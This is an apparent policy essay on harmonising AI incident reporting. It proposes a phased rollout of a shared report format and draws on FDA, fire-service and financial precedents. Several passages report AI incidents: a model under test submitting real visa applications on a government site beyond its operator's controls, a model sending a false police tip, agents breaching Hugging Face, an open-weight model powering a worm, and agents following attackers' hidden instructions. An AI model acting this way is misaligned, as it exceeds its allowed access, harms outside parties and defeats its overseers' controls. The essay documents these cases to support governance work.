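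Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and incidents. It plans to seek agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes China, India and the United States, so a definition agreed there would reach further than the OECD's.

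Mengesha points to two older systems as precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard classes for nuclear incidents, so that officials don't have to negotiate what words mean during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to assess certain outbreaks within 48 hours and, if one may be an international emergency, to notify the World Health Organization within another 24.

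An urgent message between governments needs far fewer facts than a company's report. A severity level, the affected system, the immediate danger and a contact would be enough to start a conversation, and the sender could explain the cause later. The United States and China could agree on such a message without agreeing on what companies must report at home.

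## What would a rollout plan for a shared AI safety measure contain?

If AI developers are to draw their incident reports for the EU, California and New York from one master record, they and the regulators need a plan for starting at the same time. Thaler concluded from several internet transitions that a good plan has at least six parts:

1. an account of what is already in use;
2. an explanation of what each party gains or loses;
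3. phases, with criteria for moving from one to the next;
4. a way to measure success;
5. a contingency plan;
6. a way to inform everyone affected and act on their comments.

The plan below applies this list to incident reporting. Its dates and targets are illustrative and do not come from any published proposal.

### Forms already in use

The convenor would start by listing the existing reporting forms. Besides the state and EU requirements, these include the OECD's 29 fields and a process that the US government began to build in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's SI Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked a senior defence official to design a way to do it. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices, with channels for reporting incidents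 and near misses. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. If the convenor left out the federal process, developers could end up with one more form instead of fewer.

The list should also cover what each form means by its terms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it. One company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. Software could copy both dates into a new form, but they would still mean different things. Thaler finds that translators can often handle differences in format seamlessly but can almost never handle differences in meaning.

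When a reporting format changes, old reports may lack details that the new format requires. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been replacing its format for reports of drug side effects. According to FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), the old format rates a whole case as serious or not, while the new one rates each event. If a patient had a rash and a fall, a "serious" rating in the old format does not show which of the two was serious.

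### Who would gain, and who would lead?

Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort an analysis of incentives. If a large developer had five reportable incidents a year and saved 20 hours of paperwork on each, it would save only 100 hours a year. It would still face the legal risk of candid reports, which Hoefer thinks could be as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Regulators would get comparable reports but would have to change their own software. A small firm that reports to one authority would gain almost nothing. Most of the benefit would go to people whom a future incident might harm, so developers are unlikely to switch without a legal requirement.

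The OECD would be a reasonable convenor. It wrote the best-known set of fields, and the G7 has already asked it to find a way to monitor a voluntary code for advanced AI, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum could recruit the largest developers, but small firms might not trust a group that their biggest competitors founded. The OECD cannot bind anyone, so the EU's AI Office and the two state offices would have to set the date.

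### From pilot to binding date

| Phase | What happens | Target | If developers or authorities miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, January to March 2027 | The convenor drafts version 1 of the record | All three authorities agree to accept it, and 8 of the 10 largest developers join the pilot | Start the pilot with those that agree, but announce no binding date |
| Pilot, April to September 2027 | 12 developers, four of them small, each write up five invented incidents on the old forms and the new one | Two reviewers agree on severity in 80% of reports, and 95% contain every fact the old forms required | Redefine and retest the fields that failed, and go ahead with the rest |
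| Coexistence, October 2027 to June 2028 | Authorities accept either form | By 31 March, 80% of developers with a reporting duty have filed a valid test report | Keep the date, unless an authority's own system is not ready |
| Binding date, 1 July 2028 | Developers must use the new record for new incidents | By 31 December, 95% of new reports are valid and no case remains on an old form | Keep the old forms closed to new cases, and help or fine the late developers individually |

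Developers would fill in both versions during the pilot so that reviewers could check whether the new one had lost anything. During the coexistence period, they would need to fill in only one. The American fire service had a similar period when it replaced a national reporting system dating from 1975. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *NFIRS Sunset*, fire departments could report 2025 incidents in either system, but were not to use both unless local or state rules required it. All 2026 incidents had to go into the new system, and the old one was to close in February.

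By late June the new system held more than 15 million reports, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *National Emergency Response Information System (NERIS) Surpasses 15 million in All-Hazards Reporting* (2026). Federal funding probably helped, since departments that receive certain grants must agree to report. The total does not show how many departments stopped reporting when the old system closed.

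Fire departments report incidents constantly, but an AI developer might go a year without a reportable one. The share of real reports in the new format would therefore be a poor measure of readiness, so the target for the coexistence period uses test reports.

The FDA began accepting a new report format in January 2024, with two rules that a rollout plan could adopt. It expects any company that starts using the new format to stay with it, and its guidance lets companies without the necessary software type their reports into a web form. Even with this option and full legal authority over the companies, the FDA gave them an extra six months before ending the old format on 30 September 2026.

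Some AI cases would still be open on the binding date, because the EU code gives developers up to 60 days after an incident is resolved to submit the final report. Developers could finish those cases on the old forms until 31 December 2028, when the authorities would transfer any that remained.

A regulator should never reject a report of a death because it came on the wrong form, so the binding date would work differently from Chrome's or Swift's. The authority would accept the report, give the developer ten days to refile it correctly, and fine the developer if it failed to do so.

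### When a target is missed

Suppose the pilot reviewers agree on severity in only 38 of the 60 reports (63 per cent), against a target of 48. The convenor would publish the disagreements, rewrite the definitions and test them on new cases. If the reviewers still disagreed, version 1 would leave severity out, and each authority would judge it for itself. A result of 46 would not justify this response, since a shortfall of two reports could easily be due to chance.

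Suppose 40 developers have a reporting duty, and by 31 March 2028 only 24 have filed a valid test report, short of the required 32. If most of the others are waiting for an authority to finish its website, the authorities could postpone the binding date once, by three months. They should keep the date if the website works and the developers have not started. From 1 July, developers could use a web form to enter each fact in turn. If a developer didn't know a fact, such as the model version, it could enter "unknown" and a date by which it expected to find out.

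The new record might also have a serious fault, such as revealing confidential details to the wrong authority. Open cases would still use the old forms until the end of 2028, so authorities could let everyone use those forms again while the convenor fixed the problem. The securities industry had no such option after its move to T+1.

To measure progress, the convenor could publish the number of developers that had passed the test and the average time a report took. The convenor would also need to reach small developers that have never heard of the OECD's framework, perhaps through the companies whose models they use. A practice form would help, such as the training-only spreadsheet that BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) describes for the common format that banks use.

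### Adapting the plan to provenance and agent identity

| | Incident reporting | Content provenance | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data originates | Logs of the developer or operator, and sometimes the victim | The generator, camera or editor | The agent's operator, and the user who gives permission |
| Who can refuse those that do not comply | Regulators can fine them but should still accept their reports | App stores and platforms, for some products | Websites and payment networks, if they know the visitor is an agent |
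| Can someone else convert late data? | The layout, but not missing facts | Between metadata formats, but not if there was never a record | No, though a hosting platform can sign for its own customers |
| Who is likely to be late | Small firms that build on other companies' models | Social media platforms, makers of older phones and some open-source generators | People who run their own agents, and small websites |

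A rollout plan for provenance could set a date for dropping the older metadata, but not for rejecting images that lack a provenance record, because billions of genuine photographs will never have one. The first version of a plan for agent identity would cover only request signing.

### Conditions peculiar to AI

AI has no equivalent of the clearing house that ran the test system for T+1, but British financial regulators have shown that several authorities can still share one form. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/2* (2026) sets out a single regime for the authority and two other regulators. From March 2027, a firm will make one submission, whichever of them needs it. The regulators kept separate thresholds, so they could agree on the form without agreeing on when firms must report. But all three work in one country, whereas AI authorities in Europe and America would probably keep separate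 websites. Somebody would also have to pay for a shared test service.

Authorities can pick from the 87 items in the banks' format and even rename them. If each AI authority chose different parts of a common record, developers would again have to prepare separate reports. A core of perhaps 15 fields that every authority accepts unchanged would be more useful than a longer list that each can choose from.

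Another difficulty is that rollouts are slow compared with AI development. The British rules will take 27 months from consultation to start date, T+1 took over three years, and the roadmap for governments in Faveri and colleagues runs to 60 months, while leading AI developers release models weeks apart. Under the 18-month plan above, developers would replace the models in the pilot several times before the binding date. That matters little if the core fields describe the event and its effects, but categories based on technology go out of date much faster. Sidhu and colleagues note that a set designed before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The convenor could keep technology-based categories in a separate list and update it every few months.

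Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly beyond the plan's reach. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer would have no logs of the attack, and the person running the worm would not report it. Authorities would need a shorter form for victims and outside researchers, who often cannot tell which model was involved. Even when they can, the form may be unclear. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), researchers reviewing a shared form for AI flaws were unsure whether to select every affected model or indicate how common the flaw was across companies.

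Attackers would also benefit from confusion about where to send a report. The October guidance from NIST and the security agencies distinguishes an agent that breaks its limits on its own from one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions. When the first report is due, the developer may not know which happened. The record should let the developer answer "unknown", in which case the report should go to both AI and cybersecurity officials. Attackers could still choose models whose operators keep no useful logs.

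### Can a common standard come too early?

If regulators had fixed a format in 2025, it might have had no suitable category for an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department processed none of the applications. Hoefer thinks this resembles what the new guidance calls a control incident, in which an agent gets past its operator's controls through significant actions that nobody instructed. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

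Other basic questions are unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether near misses should count as incidents, and whether one fault that recurs in many deployments is one incident or many. A common format would settle these questions for everyone, perhaps badly. Companies would then build software and habits around the answers, which is the excess momentum that Farrell and Saloner described.

Version negotiation would make mistakes easier to correct. Each report would carry a version number, each authority would publish the versions it accepts, and the developer's software would use the newest version that both supported. Such mechanisms need regular testing. Thaler describes how HTTP's version numbers "rusted" because many programs ignored or misread them. Every few months, the convenor could send authorities test reports with new version numbers and unfamiliar fields to check that their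 systems still handled them.

This would keep reports coming in, but it wouldn't keep the figures comparable. Suppose authorities receive 40 reports in the first year and 60 in the second, after a new version adds near misses. If 25 of the 60 are near misses, incidents of the original kind fell from 40 to 35 while the total rose by half. Near misses are easy to subtract if the record marks them. But if the definition of severity changed, someone would have to reclassify a sample of old reports to compare the two years.

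A fixed review date would also help. The FCA plans to review its rules two years after they start, but AI changes quickly enough to justify a first review after one year, in July 2029. Reviewers should have the power to delete fields that nobody uses. Some should come from outside, because reviewers may be reluctant to admit that the whole approach was wrong, especially if they designed it.

The objection is a good reason to keep the first version small but a weaker reason to wait, because the EU and the two states have already written untested definitions into their rules. Companies must use those definitions with or without a common format.

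### Would it favour large firms?

A requirement that costs every firm the same amount burdens small firms most. If proper logging and reporting cost €50,000 a year, that would be 5 per cent of revenue for a firm that brings in €1 million a year, and 0.01 per cent for one that brings in €500 million. Large developers can also send more staff to the meetings where the convenor chooses the fields.

The FCA reduced this burden after consulting firms. Its *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) gives about 90 per cent of firms a short form with ten required questions. An AI format could do the same, and the convenor could reserve seats for small developers and provide free software.

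However, a short form does not make an investigation easier. A small firm that builds on another company's model may need that company's logs to explain what happened. The plan could require model suppliers to provide the logs before the report is due, but a supplier that fears a lawsuit may resist. Such dependence is common in finance, where more than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party.

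### Would companies just fill in the form?

A company can file a complete report on time and learn nothing from it. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting incident data does not in itself reduce risk. Measuring only whether reports are on time can also hide slow detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October, according to Hoefer. Measuring the delay from the date of detection would have missed most of it.

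Better measures would include how long each incident took to detect, the share of incidents that outsiders found first, and how often a fault returned after a company said it had fixed it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests using independent databases to check what companies report. Suppose companies report 20 incidents, a database lists 15, and five appear in both. The database then contains a quarter of the incidents that companies reported. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the true total is about 60, twice the 30 recorded across both lists. This estimate would probably be too low, because the most visible incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

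Companies could manipulate these measures too. A company that looks less carefully for incidents will detect fewer of them, so regulators should not treat a low count as success. Regulators could encourage honest reporting by limiting the penalties for early reports, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation, which combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports.

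The format would also not change the legal thresholds for reporting. When OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI notified the EU, but Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI, an AI policy research group, therefore recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. California would need new legislation to do this.
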